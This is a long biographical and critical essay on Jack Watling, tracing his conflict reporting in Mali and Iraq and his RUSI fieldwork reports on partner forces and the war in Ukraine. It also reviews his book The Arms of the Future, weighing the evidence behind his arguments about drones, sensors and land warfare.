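# Jack Watling: from conflict reporting to military research at RUSI

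## Reporting on civil wars and a PhD in history

Jack Watling is a British military analyst who studies how armies fight on land. He works at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), an independent defence and security research institute in London. RUSI's staff profile, *Dr Jack Watling*, lists him as Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences. He is best known for RUSI reports based on fieldwork, on subjects including Ukraine and partner forces (local armies that an outside state trains instead of sending its own troops). He was previously a journalist, and in January 2018 he was still writing articles as a freelance while working towards a doctorate in history.

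His only documented desk job from those years was at NewsFixed, where he was planning editor for two years. A planning editor plans which stories to cover and who can cover them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Jack Merlin Watling*, he coordinated a network of 700 reporters across the Middle East and Africa. His biographies give no dates for the post.

The rest was freelance work, nearly all of it on civil conflict. The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that gives grants for reporting, including to Watling, says his work appeared in outlets including Reuters, Foreign Policy, the Guardian, The Atlantic, VICE News, Haaretz and IHS Jane's Intelligence Review, a specialist security magazine.

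### "The Struggle for Mali"

The best-known piece is a long Guardian article that Watling wrote with Paul Raymond, a journalist who speaks Arabic and French. They did much of the reporting around June 2015, and the Guardian published it that November, days after gunmen took 170 hostages at a luxury hotel in Bamako, Mali's capital, and killed 19 of them. The full text is on the European Press Prize website.

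In 2012, Tuareg nationalists who had come home from Libya with heavy weapons after serving in Muammar Gaddafi's army started an uprising in northern Mali. Army chiefs, angry at the government's handling of it, staged a coup. The rebels and their Islamist allies then drove the army out of an area the size of Spain. The jihadists among them pushed the Tuaregs aside and ruled Timbuktu for ten months. French and Malian troops retook the town in January 2013, but most government officials did not return.

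In Timbuktu the reporters met Ibrahim Maiga, a doctor who was left responsible for the health of 60,000 people when the officials fled. They also met Daouda Ali Maiga, an imam and headmaster. Daouda is a Salafist, a follower of an austere form of Islam that rejects customs such as praying at the graves of holy men. His school had more than 400 pupils, and when the war wrecked the local economy he stopped charging fees and raised the money from charities in the Gulf. He had also sat as a judge on the jihadists' sharia court. The court ordered the amputation of a young man's hand over a stolen sack of rice, and Ibrahim Maiga treated the stump.

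In Bamako, the reporters covered two national religious leaders. Mahmoud Dicko, a Salafist trained in Saudi Arabia, was president of the High Islamic Council, which brings together around 400 religious associations. His deputy and rival, Chérif Ousmane Madani Haïdara, came from the Maliki tradition, a school of Islamic law that allows for local custom and has dominated Mali since the 13th century. The reporters interviewed Haïdara at his palatial home on the first night of Ramadan and followed Dicko as he opened new mosques. They also talked to the director of a Salafist charity, the minister for religious affairs, a female theologian, and a witch doctor living with a community of Rastafarians on a hill above the city.

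Watling and Raymond use these meetings to build an argument about patronage. The Malian state had left the north and had never provided much in much of the rest of the country. Lassa, a village that the capital was absorbing as it grew, had no clinic or pharmacy. Religious leaders with money provided services instead. The charity Al-Farouk sponsored more than 300 mosques and 30 clinics and moved over $3 million a year into Mali, while Haïdara had built his own network of schools and hospitals with private donations.

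These men held no political office, but their moral authority and practical usefulness gave them political power. In 2009 the High Islamic Council brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets against a law that would have widened girls' inheritance rights and ended wives' duty to obey their husbands, and the president refused to sign it. In 2012 the government sent Dicko to talk to the jihadists in Timbuktu. By 2015 the president was calling him twice a week.

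The reporters worried most that competition among the patrons and their foreign backing were turning religious practice into a sign of political loyalty. Malians who once called each other Muslims had begun to say Wahhabist, Sufi or Shia. Haïdara blamed the Gulf for all of this, but the reporters also noted his own ties to the Moroccan court and to Turkey's Gülen movement.

Interviews are good evidence for only some of this, and they are strongest when people admit things that reflect badly on them. The minister for religious affairs, for example, conceded that his department did not know how many mosques Mali had, who ran them or who paid for them. The reporters' own observations are also some evidence, such as seeing two police officers salute Dicko's car in an officially secular state.

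Other claims rest on the word of people with a stake in them. Daouda said that he had joined the court under duress and resigned because the jihadists would not execute one of their own Arab fighters for killing a child, an objection to leniency rather than to harsh sentences. The article reports both statements, and no interview could settle which should count for more. A Maliki leader on the same council's executive committee charged that Dicko was taking over the country with Saudi money, and estimated that Salafists made up only 15% of the population. The reporters had firmer evidence about Saudi intentions from diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks.

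A few dozen conversations, many of them with prominent men, also cannot establish how many Malians depended on imams for schooling or medicine, and the minister had no data that could provide an official figure. Haïdara's network dates from the 1990s and the victory over the family law from 2009, so religious power was growing well before the army lost the north. Watling and Raymond accept this when they write that 2012 increased the council's power. The evidence fits chronic state weakness better than sudden collapse.

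Watling and Raymond also reported for VICE News on the foreign troops in the country. In *On Patrol With the Soldiers Battling Bandits, Islamist Militants, and Mistrust*, they covered the UN's deadliest-ever peacekeeping mission and found its results mixed. The Guardian article brought them wider notice, and the European Press Prize shortlisted it in 2016 in the category that NSI's *Dr. Jack Watling Biography* calls the Distinguished Writing Award.

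### Iraq in The Atlantic

Between October 2016 and January 2018 Watling wrote five articles on Iraq for The Atlantic. Defense One, an American defence news site that republished them, lists all five on its author page, *Jack Watling*, which describes him as a "Freelance journalist". The articles read as one argument, starting with oil, about who holds power when a government is short of money.

Oil brought in up to 99% of the Iraqi government's revenue, and Baghdad kept its hold on the provinces partly by distributing that money. The war against the Islamic State (ISIS), which had seized Mosul and much of the north-west in 2014, diverted huge sums to the army and the militias. In January 2017, Donald Trump repeated that the United States "should have kept the oil". Watling (2017) replied in *Why Iraq Needs the Oil* that Iraq had none to spare. He argued that taking it would aggravate the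 country's most sensitive political divisions and damage two of Trump's own aims, defeating ISIS and supporting the Kurds.

*The Shia Power Brokers of the New Iraq*, published in Defense One in 2016, describes how Karbala, the southern city that holds the shrine of Imam Hussein, supported displaced people when money ran short. The president of the provincial council told Watling that in 2015 the government had still been providing housing, water and medical care for the province's roughly 200,000 displaced people. A year later the province relied on private donations, which the shrines managed. The shrines also had gifts from abroad, a large investment portfolio and the offerings of a pilgrimage that drew over 20 million people in 2015. According to their officials, they also printed the education ministry's textbooks.

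Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior cleric in Shia Islam, held that clerics should give moral counsel and stay out of government. Watling argued that this had become very hard. In *Sistani's State; the Growing Power of Iraq’s Shia Authorities* (2018), the Pulitzer Center project behind this reporting, he wrote that the shrines' investments determined which neighbourhoods prospered, which was political whatever Sistani intended. Two of Sistani's possible successors were also sympathetic to clerics speaking with legal authority. Watling thought that if they began denouncing laws and ministers in public, the institutions that had done most to prop up the state might bring it down.

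The pattern is close to the one he and Raymond had described in Mali, except that the Iraqi shrines also had soldiers. After Mosul fell, Sistani issued a fatwa calling for volunteers, which led to the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), about 40 armed units that fought alongside the army. Defense One's *After ISIS, Iraq's Militias Face Another Fight* (2016) distinguishes among these units, which international media tended to describe as Iranian-backed militias. Five of the largest took money and direction from Iran. Three of the best trained and equipped belonged to the shrines, whose commanders were mostly nationalists and had refused to take Iranian weapons directly. Others answered to Iraqi politicians. About half had grown out of older militias, some of which had fought the coalition forces after 2003.

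Watling concluded that the PMF was more a struggle for influence than an institution, and the advance on Tal Afar is his best evidence. The plan for retaking Mosul left ISIS fighters a way out of the city. Hadi al-Amiri, who commanded the largest Iranian proxy, pressed the government until it agreed to close the gap. His men led the capture of the Tal Afar airfield, supported by Iraqi aircraft. British and Iraqi intelligence officers suspected that Iran cared less about the town than about the highway running west from it into Syria. Faleh al-Fayad, the national security adviser, nominally commanded the PMF, but in practice he planned its operations by negotiating with its commanders.

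Many volunteers drew their legitimacy from Sistani's fatwa, and the commander of one shrine unit, the Abbas Division, told Watling that his men would go home when Sistani said so. Watling foresaw a problem, because the units most willing to work with the government were therefore the most likely to disband. That would leave Iranian proxies and party militias, which were officially part of the state but not under its control.

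These sources call for some caution. Only vehicles belonging to the shrines or the police could enter Karbala's holy district, so Watling travelled with shrine officials, and his reporting is rather favourable to the shrines. He makes clear that the Abbas Division's strength of over 5,000 infantry, more than 80 tanks and some 44,000 reservists is its own commanders' figure. Even the size of the PMF is uncertain. In December 2016 he gave an estimate of over 60,000 fighters, and a month later he wrote of salaries for 110,000. The number of salaries may not match the number of fighters, particularly in a country where, as he had reported, army commanders kept dismissed soldiers on the books and pocketed their pay.

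Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul by the summer of 2017, and Watling's *How Can Iraq Rebuild?* examined who would pay for reconstruction. Officials were discussing a plan that would cost around $100 billion, while the UN had secured less than half of the $985 million it wanted for emergency aid alone. Small and medium-sized firms could create jobs in the recaptured towns, but Iraqi banks would rarely lend to them, so they needed foreign partners. Those partners wanted detailed proposals and honest institutions first. Small manufacturers, unlike big oil companies, often cannot absorb the cost of bribes. Watling's solution was privatisation and economic reform on a scale that would have been ambitious even in peacetime. He warned that the insurgency could return if people had no jobs or services.

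The last article, *The Remarkable Resilience of the Prime Minister of Iraq* (2018), which the Pulitzer Center also published, is the most hopeful. Watling argues that observers had underrated Haider al-Abadi, a compromise candidate who took office after the rout at Mosul. His main example is Kirkuk, whose oil field Kurdish forces had held since 2014. When the Kurdish regional government called a referendum on independence, Abadi sent in troops with limited objectives and persuaded one of the two main Kurdish parties to withdraw.

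Watling also noticed that in the 48 hours before the operation several PMF units close to the government left the Kirkuk area for the western border, so that Iran's allies took a central part. He read this as Abadi separating the "good" militias from the "bad" ones before confronting the latter. He may be right, but the movements fit at least as well with the Tal Afar story, in which a commander close to Iran demanded a leading role and got it. The forecast that Iran's involvement in Iraq had "likely peaked" is also open to doubt, since it rests mostly on what would have been sensible for Tehran at a time of tight budgets and protests. Watling quoted Aniseh Tabrizi of RUSI, among other experts, in support of it.

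### Where he reported from

Watling's biographies list more countries than these articles cover, and he did not necessarily work in every country he wrote about. There is firm evidence that he worked in Mali and Iraq. The Guardian printed his photographs from Timbuktu and Bamako, The Atlantic datelined two of the articles from Karbala, and the Pulitzer Center credits him with pictures taken in Iraq in 2017. His article on Iraq's reconstruction, however, draws on a conference that the Iraqi government held in London.

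RUSI says he worked "in" Iraq, Mali and Rwanda but "on" Yemen, which suggests that he covered that war from outside the country. Only the biographies mention his work in Rwanda, and no bylined article shows what he did there. NSI's 2022 biography and a bookseller's author note, Abbey's *War by Others Means*, list Brunei as a place where he worked before RUSI, but neither describes the work as journalism. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Jack Watling* does not mention Brunei.

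In 2017 Watling won the Breakaway Award at the International Media Awards, which honour journalism that improves understanding between peoples, especially in the Middle East. According to the Next Century Foundation's *Media Awards*, the Breakaway Award is for journalists "of outstanding promise" who have made "a courageous difference". It recognises a journalist early in their career, whereas the European Press Prize had picked out a single article.

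### The doctorate

Throughout this period Watling was a research student at Birkbeck, part of the University of London. His thesis, *Attitudes towards civil war among British officials, 1900-1924* (2018), remains unpublished. His biographies describe it as a study of how Britain's policy responses to civil war evolved in the early twentieth century. The title suggests a slightly different subject: what officials thought, which may not have become policy. Birkbeck's repository lists the title and year but not the wars he studied, so it is unclear whether he covered the Russian and Irish civil wars, which both fall within his dates.

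## RUSI reports based on fieldwork, from partner forces to Ukraine

None of Watling's biographies gives the date he joined RUSI. He was still freelancing in January 2018 and had co-written a RUSI paper on Britain's amphibious forces by November 2019, so he probably joined between those dates. He started as Research Fellow for Land Warfare. NSI's March 2022 biography still gave him that title, and by July he was Senior Research Fellow.

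His early subjects included Iran's strategic culture (the habits of thought that shape its use of force), deterring Russia, and the future of fires (artillery, rockets and other weapons that strike from a distance). Most of these subjects bear on what an army should buy and how it should organise. According to RUSI, Watling works closely with the British military on how it plans to fight. The study that drew most on his reporting was about partner forces.

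### Training other people's armies

Watling wrote *War by Others' Means* with Nick Reynolds, a RUSI land warfare researcher who also co-wrote the Ukraine studies described below. RUSI published it in November 2020. The paper begins with Mosul, which 90,000 troops took nine months to retake from ISIS. Some units suffered casualty rates of over 40%, while Western casualties there and in Raqqa, the ISIS stronghold in Syria, numbered in the tens. Western governments found it attractive to have partner forces do most of the fighting, and by 2020 Britain was prioritising the training of foreign forces.

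The historical record was discouraging. Allied trainers failed with the anti-Bolshevik Russians in 1919 and the Americans failed in South Vietnam, although the British did well in Oman. A senior American official who had designed training for the Afghan military told Watling that the United States had succeeded earlier in South America but "seemed to forget all that and repeat all our mistakes". Much of the existing research attributed failure to things no training team can change, such as a country's schools or its government's tolerance of corruption. Watling and Reynolds accepted that this might be right, but it is not much help to an officer ordered to train the unit anyway. They concentrated on what the outside state can decide: which partner to back, what to teach, who should teach it, what equipment to hand over and when to leave.

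They considered British training in 58 countries, along with many other states' missions, and picked eleven cases or groups of cases for which they had evidence from several sides. These run from the Arab Revolt of 1916 to the training of Mali's army after 2012. They then searched the records of several dozen weaker cases for anything that contradicted their conclusions. This was a sensible check, but because they chose the main cases for the quality of the evidence, the book cannot show how often such missions succeed.

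The paper overlaps with Watling's earlier work. The research began in August 2015, soon after his trip to Mali, and one of the interviews dates from January 2017, when he was writing about Iraq for The Atlantic. The paper discusses Iran's training of the PMF, the Iraqi militias he had covered. It also discusses the Allied intervention in Russia, which falls within the period he studied for his doctorate. Historians have written little about the training there, so this part of the paper relies heavily on archives.

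The 2017 interview was with a former officer who had overseen counterterrorism missions. When the funding for one operation expired, he used what he called "the Bourne manoeuvre" and continued it under a new name, with the same people doing the same work. The official papers recorded a different funding source and a slightly different rationale, so a historian relying on them alone would have counted two operations.

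In a *Land Power Library* review for the Australian Army Research Centre, Bryant praised the authors for being transparent about how they reached their conclusions. Wavell Room (2020), a British military website, noted how close RUSI is to the centre of British military thinking. In Ukraine, Watling got much closer to an army at war, and transparency became harder.

### Before and after the invasion

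As Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border in February 2022, Watling and Reynolds were in the country interviewing officers and intelligence officials, whom they identify only by letters. *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022), published nine days before the invasion, argued that Moscow would rather take Ukraine by subversion than by force.

They described a campaign under Dmitry Kozak, the deputy Kremlin chief of staff, who had been chairing coordination meetings for over a year. Kyiv had noticed disruption to its coal supply and a concerted effort to push up energy prices over the winter. Russian agents of influence blamed the Ukrainian authorities for the cost of living, and the security service tracked attempts to get small business owners to protest. The threat of war also did damage by scaring off investors and insurers. Moscow hoped for a political crisis that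 would bring more accommodating politicians to power. A rapid seizure by force was its second choice, but they warned of a serious risk that it would resort to this. They also reported that the troops on the border, unlike those of the previous spring, had the supporting units they needed to invade.

Watling and Reynolds were right about the troops, and right that Ukrainians would fight. The order of Moscow's preferences looks less certain, because that November they reported that Russia's security service, the FSB, had been planning an occupation since July 2021. In February they had treated Russia's opinion surveys of Ukrainians as a way to find out which pressures caused unrest, but in November they described the surveys as preparation for occupying the country. Their first reading may reflect their sources, many of whom were intelligence and security officials whose work included countering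 subversion.

In RUSI's *Operation Z* (April 2022), Watling and Reynolds acknowledged another error. Before the invasion, they had feared that Ukraine's conventional military would be destroyed, though more slowly than Moscow hoped. In a newspaper interview listed as RUSI's *Russia is radicalising its citizens for summer offensive in Ukraine, says report* (2022), Reynolds expected a summer offensive and thought that Moscow could use Victory Day, on 9 May, to mobilise a larger force. Russia kept attacking in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, until July, but did not begin mobilising until the autumn.

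### The General Staff's data

Watling's next major Ukraine report had two Ukrainian co-authors who had helped run the war, Lieutenant General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and Oleksandr Danylyuk, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. Watling and Reynolds had worked in Ukraine in six different months of 2022. The General Staff gave the team its operational data, and the team also had copies of captured Russian orders.

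*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) uses Russian orders to reconstruct a plan to invade Ukraine within ten days and annex it by August. Deception kept Ukrainian units away from Kyiv and gave Russia a 12:1 advantage in forces north of the capital. But the secrecy also left Russian units unprepared for their tasks, and there was no fallback plan. Watling and his co-authors argue that massed fire from two artillery brigades did more to blunt the attack on Kyiv than the anti-tank missiles that had dominated the news.

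After that the problem was ammunition. Russia had started with 2,433 artillery guns against Ukraine's 1,176. Ukraine matched Russian fire for about six weeks, then ran short, and by June Russia was firing ten times as much. This is hard to reconcile with the daily figures for Donbas, where Russian guns fired around 20,000 rounds a day and the Ukrainian total "rarely exceeded 6,000". A ten-to-one ratio would put the usual Ukrainian figure near 2,000, which is possible, but readers cannot check it.

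The data on drones were new and have a clearer basis. Ukrainian forces lost around 90% of the drones they used between February and July 2022. A quadcopter lasted about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six. Only about a third of missions succeeded, mostly because Russian electronic warfare (the jamming and interception of signals) cut the control link, dazzled the sensors or stopped the drone from fixing a target's position. In other cases, the target had moved before the drone arrived. The report concluded that most drones should be cheap enough to lose and that every part of an army needs them.

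Much of the final chapter covers British military shortcomings. At the height of the battle for Donbas, Russia fired more ammunition in two days than Britain's armed forces had in stock. British rules also made it easier for gunners to fire live howitzer shells over a civilian road than to fly a drone over it to see what they were hitting. Watling and his co-authors wanted Britain to classify drones as munitions instead of aircraft.

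The authors called their report, which has no citations, "methodologically problematic" and asked readers to treat it as testimony. Ukrainian losses shaped their judgements about which tactics worked, but they could not publish the figures. This is the biggest gap, because no outsider can judge whether holding a position was worthwhile without knowing how many soldiers were lost holding it. The authors preferred to publish an imperfect study while governments were still making decisions about weapons and training. Hoadley (2022), in *Lessons from Ukraine the West should learn*, welcomed it as an insight into the Ukrainian view of the fighting and repeated the warning that the authors had been unable to verify everything.

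### Ten brigades

The next report, *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), does have footnotes, although most of the interviewees cited in them are anonymous. Watling and Reynolds interviewed members of ten Ukrainian brigades, mainly officers, in April and May 2023, as well as staff who collected lessons for the General Staff. They compared these accounts with the observations of Ukraine's foreign partners and with publicly available images. To avoid presenting anecdotes as a trend, they mostly kept to points on which soldiers from different parts of the front agreed. They wrote the report in Ukraine from field notes and called it "reportage".

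Watling and Reynolds found that the Russian army had largely given up the mixed battalion groups it had invaded with and was sorting its infantry by task. The lowest category, called "disposable", consisted of prisoners, conscripts from occupied Luhansk and Donetsk, and poorly trained civilians. Two to five of these men would advance on a Ukrainian position and skirmish, often until they were dead, and then another team would follow by the same route. The defenders had to shoot, which used up ammunition and revealed their positions. Meanwhile, other disposable troops dug foxholes closer to the Ukrainian line. Snipers, artillery spotters and heavy-weapon crews took these over and directed accurate fire from up to 2 km away. If a team got surprisingly far, the Russians had found a weak point and could prepare a proper assault. They thought the popular phrase "human wave attacks" was misleading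 because the attacks worked as reconnaissance.

The best-known figure from these reports is that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. This estimate is based on three interviews, at least one with a General Staff officer. It is not broken down by type or cause, and it cannot be compared with the previous year's 90% loss rate without the number of drones in use.

The claim about radios is weaker. Watling and Reynolds reported that the Russians were apparently decrypting Ukraine's encrypted Motorola radios almost in real time. Their footnote cites two officers of the same brigade and a single incident, in which a Russian headquarters warned its troops about a Ukrainian artillery strike before it landed. A captured radio with the right key would have given the same warning. Watling and Reynolds had also seen a technical assessment of the Russian system they thought responsible, but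 they gave no results from it.

Other research on the same subjects broadly supports RUSI's findings. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of the Russian military in 2023 also found that it could learn and adapt, but struggled with troop quality and could not turn its advantages in equipment into significant gains.

### Two villages

Ukraine's counteroffensive began in June 2023. In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds had declined to predict how it would go. The overall plan and losses were still secret in September, when they published *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a case study of two weeks of fighting over two small villages, Novodarivka and Rivnopil. They used participants' accounts, maps and documents captured from Russian command posts, satellite images, and unpublished video.

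On 4 June Ukrainian troops fired explosive charges across a minefield to clear two lanes, each six metres wide, into Novodarivka. Tanks led the first column, but the armoured trucks behind them bogged down in the churned-up ground and blocked the lane. Two Russian tanks then knocked out the vehicles one after another. A second company tried the other lane, came under fire from two more tanks, swerved off course and hit mines. The Ukrainians lost two companies' worth of vehicles, but some infantry from both columns reached the village on foot and gradually took it after reinforcements arrived.

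At Rivnopil the Ukrainians were more careful. Two tanks and a smoke screen held the attention of the Russian company in front of the village, while a platoon opened fire from the east as if about to assault. When the defenders shifted to meet it, another platoon that had crept up on the western side rushed the thinned trenches. The Russians fled, and five were captured. Ukrainian losses were light.

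Watling and Reynolds concluded that carefully planned attacks saved lives and vehicles but were slow enough to let the Russians recover. Each attack moved the line forward by 700 to 1,200 metres. The body of the report gives the time taken as three days, or roughly 230 to 400 metres a day, while the summary gives five days, or roughly 140 to 240 metres a day.

*Stormbreak* has the best mix of evidence of these reports. A captured map shows where the Russians had placed their troops, and satellite pictures show the columns in the minefield. Watling and Reynolds say that the two villages were typical, but readers cannot check this against the rest of the front because those figures were too sensitive to publish. They let the Ukrainian military check the text before publication for anything that would compromise operations or tactics, but kept responsibility for the content.

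Such access gives the reports detail that a researcher in London could not get, but that detail comes from one side. The reports rely on captured papers and Ukrainian accounts for information about Russian soldiers, not on interviews with them. Ukrainian officers have an interest in securing foreign aid, and describing a capable enemy can help. The praise for Russian jamming and engineering in *Meatgrinder* therefore calls for some caution, although an army's admission that its enemy is good at something usually deserves more trust than a boast.

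Watling, Reynolds and Danylyuk described their sources even less precisely in a 2024 study of Russian covert activity, citing documents obtained from the Russian special services and interviews with "relevant official bodies". The Economist, quoted in RUSI's *Russian spies are back*, presumed that these bodies were intelligence agencies. Another researcher would need the same contacts to repeat the work.

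### The failed offensive and a forecast

The counteroffensive achieved none of its objectives. In *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, published in July, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) tried to explain why and corrected the emphasis of some of their earlier work. Tactical problems like those at Novodarivka explained why particular assaults failed, but decisions made months earlier had created the conditions for those failures.

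The original plan was for 12 brigades to break through on a 30 km front, isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days and push on towards Melitopol, which would have cut Russia's land route to Crimea. If the brigades moved quickly, they would face only six Russian regiments. But Ukraine's partners took four months to decide on the equipment, and only part of it arrived in time. Ukraine gave most of the main attack to newly raised brigades while experienced troops held the line elsewhere, and it spread its forces and ammunition over several directions. Its planners then hoped that a sudden attack would make the Russians break, as they had near Kharkiv in 2022. The Russians, who had known where the attack would come and roughly when, held and could fight with all 105,000 troops they had in the sector.

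The authors wrote this report with the General Staff and stated that it was "not an impartial piece of analysis". They had spoken at length to Ukraine's foreign partners but used none of their data. They preferred the General Staff's figures because a consistent method allowed comparison over time, though they accepted that other estimates were sometimes more precise. They also criticised Ukraine's planning, identifying its hope of a Russian collapse as the most serious error.

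They also wrote that new Ukrainian offensives were "not viable in the foreseeable future" because rebuilding an attacking force takes so long. That forecast was soon tested when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 and took a large area within days, though Russia had recovered almost all of it by the following spring.

The forecast, as worded, was proved wrong within weeks, when the Kursk attack hit a thinly defended stretch of border and surprised the Russians, which the 2023 offensive had failed to do. This also points to a problem with working so closely with the General Staff. The researchers either did not know about the operation or could not have mentioned it, and either way readers would have been misled about what Ukraine could do next.

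A narrower version of the forecast, that Ukraine could not soon repeat a large breakthrough attempt against prepared lines, was more accurate. Russia was still gaining ground in late 2025, when RBC-Ukraine put the Russian advance at 8.8 square kilometres a day in October and almost 21 in November. Watling was still visiting Ukraine in August 2025, when he took the cover photograph for RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which shows Ukrainian infantry on the attack.

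## The Arms of the Future and his case on drones and automation

At Novodarivka in June 2023, Ukrainian troops massed armoured vehicles for a quick breakthrough, much as Western armies train to do. In *The Arms of the Future*, which Bloomsbury published the same year, Watling argues that such attacks now fail for general reasons and considers what sort of army could still attack. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24-18 ~ The Arms of the Future* (2024) quotes a passage in which he says he wanted to lay out the decisions behind a combined arms force that could "remain competitive over the coming decades". Such a force uses infantry, armour, artillery, drones and other arms together so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

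### Why massing troops fails

Watling's argument starts from three trends, which Garicano describes in *How should armies fight?*, a November 2026 review for the magazine Works in Progress. Sensors detect things from further away, weapons have a longer range, and munitions are more precise. One soldier can carry an acoustic sensor that identifies a tank 10 km away, and a radar operator can spot vehicles assembling at 50 km. Eighty years ago, heavy artillery firing at 16 km missed by an average of about 50 metres. In recent tests it missed by an average of 2 metres at 70 km. It would probably be less accurate in combat, since an enemy who jams satellite navigation can throw guided munitions off. But even an error ten times larger would be smaller than the old one, at more than four times the range.

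Generals have traditionally tried to combine surprise with concentration by assembling a large force in secret and overwhelming the enemy at one point before help can arrive. If the enemy sees the vehicles gathering and shells them within minutes, the attackers lose both advantages. Watling described two further problems in his October 2025 RUSI paper on attacks in Ukraine. Defenders in neighbouring sectors can hit the attackers without moving, so massing troops at one point no longer isolates the enemy there. Defenders can also attack the supply vehicles, which are often easier targets than the leading troops, and the attack then stalls.

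Armies can respond by spreading out and digging in. This works well in defence, but a scattered army can only attack piecemeal and will lose a lot of people doing it. Armies can also fight from cities, where buildings hide soldiers and stop shells. But an army that gives up the countryside risks being cut off, and holding a city does not dislodge the enemy from anywhere else.

Watling prefers attacking the sensors because it is the only one of these choices that lets an army take ground with tolerable losses. If the enemy cannot see for a few hours, troops can gather, take one objective and disperse again. He promises only this short window for movement, not a return to the long tank offensives of 1940. He still expects a lot of fighting in towns. In an endorsement on RUSI's *The Arms of the Future* page, the academic Anthony King writes that the objective of such an attack will almost certainly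 be urban.

### The army he would build

Frank Hoffman, a former US Marine at the National Defense University, reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point and describes the army Watling designs. It has four parts:

- **Manoeuvre:** mobile groups scout, screen the rest of the army and hunt the enemy's scouts.
- **Fires:** rocket artillery, guns and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) work with their own target-finders and jammers.
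- **Assault:** battalions built for urban fighting each have three armoured companies, one of engineers and one of robots.
- **Support:** this part handles command, supply, electronic warfare and the protection of bases.

Most armies prefer units that can do a bit of everything. In his review of the book for Wavell Room, *#WavellReviews the Arms of the Future* (2023), Joshua Huminski reports Watling's argument that generalists suit peacetime but specialists are worth more in a war. Watling also thinks it is inefficient and expensive to modernise in the usual way, by adding new equipment to an army's old structure.

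The tanks he proposes would weigh at most 54 tons, less than most Western tanks do now. He argues that adding armour cannot keep pace with weapons, because weapons are improving exponentially while further work on protection brings diminishing returns. His tanks would rely partly on active protection systems, which shoot down incoming munitions, and largely on deception for the rest of their protection. As he puts it, "it is in casting illusions that armies can regain survivability". Medical, engineering and supply units would need more armour than they have today, because the rear is no longer out of range.

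### One attack, step by step

In the October 2025 paper, Watling combined the accounts of several Ukrainian officers into a sequence of about seven phases for an attack, lasting five to ten days. Suppose a battalion has to take a village surrounded by open fields.

The attackers begin with the enemy's reconnaissance drones and the crews who fly them. Until they have reduced their numbers, their own drones will not survive long enough to find the guns, air defences, jammers and drone crews that protect the village, some of them 30 km beyond the contested area. Next they hit these targets and make the supply routes dangerous. Some movement can continue, as long as the enemy loses at least as much as it gains by relieving the garrison. Then they wear down the positions in the village itself, whose defenders can no longer replace their losses. Each stage takes a day or two.

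The attackers then wait for favourable conditions, often rain and wind, which hamper drones more than artillery. The last stages follow quickly. Drones stay overhead to stop the defenders from shifting position and to keep the attackers' map accurate. Artillery and jamming suppress the defence. The jamming also interferes with the attackers' own drones, so unguided shells become more useful at this point. Infantry arrive in armoured vehicles, supported by a few tanks, and clear the village. Fresh troops then replace them and dig new positions, avoiding the old ones.

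The window in this example is the short period when the garrison is cut off, pinned down and poorly observed. Watling estimates that opening it for a single attacking company takes about a battalion's worth of supporting units.

Ukrainian officers told him that units using this method lost about 5% of their force in successful attacks on favourable terrain and 10% on unfavourable terrain, compared with up to 50% in unsuccessful assaults without it. He warns that the figures come from two commanders and a small sample. The comparison is also between successes with the method and failures without it. Failed attacks usually bring heavier losses, so some of the gap would exist whatever the method. The commanders could also call off an operation at any stage if conditions turned against them, which is an advantage of working in phases but keeps some of the worst cases out of the figures.

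### What three years of war can confirm

Garicano thinks the war has developed as the book described. Most Ukrainian soldiers live underground, some for months at a time and hundreds of metres from the next friendly unit. When they have to hold ground they prefer towns, as they did at Pokrovsk and Kostyantynivka, and one battalion commander told Watling that he needed buildings to fight from rather than reinforcements. The Russians attacking them cannot concentrate their forces or surprise the defenders, and they suffer enormous losses. A few Ukrainian units, such as the Third Assault Brigade, attack sensors before they rush forward, and this appears to be working.

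He compares Watling to Heinz Guderian, who made the case for massed tanks in 1937 and led a tank corps through the French defences in 1940. The comparison is a bit generous, because Guderian was writing before the war, while Watling had been visiting Ukraine since before the invasion and his book came out in the second year of the fighting. Much of what now looks like prediction was already visible by then. The conditions Watling described have lasted through three more years of the same war and spread further behind the front, but a different war would be a much better test of his argument.

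Ukraine achieved surprise at Kursk in August 2024, which also limits the argument. The border there was thinly defended, so the book's claim probably holds only for fronts where both sides are watching closely and have plenty of weapons in range.

The evidence is thinnest on the point that matters most to Watling, whether blinding the enemy can get armies moving again. Sutton (2026), in *The drone revolution is different at sea to on land*, argues that drones on land favour the defender and that nothing has reversed the trend. He mentions infiltration by tiny groups and armoured columns with heavy jamming, but neither is the full sequence Watling describes. Watling's own evidence, however, comes from a handful of unusually good units, and he accepts that many others lack the training or equipment to copy them. Taking a village with few losses also does not show that an army could win a campaign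 this way. Garicano himself adds that the method works only while attackers can keep blinding the enemy, and sensors are still improving.

Some of the book's details have held up well. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Ukrainian commanders still wanted tanks in small numbers. One platoon had used four captured Russian tanks for over a year, although they took between two and 12 hits per operation. Ukrainians generally found Western tanks too heavy and too hard to repair, which supports the book's case for lighter ones, though Watling gathered this evidence himself.

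The specialist reviewers admired the book, and their reservations are mostly about its proposed army structure. Hoffman was at first jarred that it has no separate system for command and reconnaissance. Watling treats command as support for the other parts, and draws on King's argument for sharing decisions more widely. Hoffman thought this needed more work, and he wanted armies to test the book's ideas urgently. He also noted that its picture of the future battlefield differs little from the US Army's. If so, the proposed structure is the most original part of the book, and also the part the war has tested least. Huminski pointed out that Watling could design an army from scratch, while real armies have existing equipment, regiments and politics to deal with. Watling's answer is a list of five priorities: networks, shooters, sensors, urban training and layered defence.

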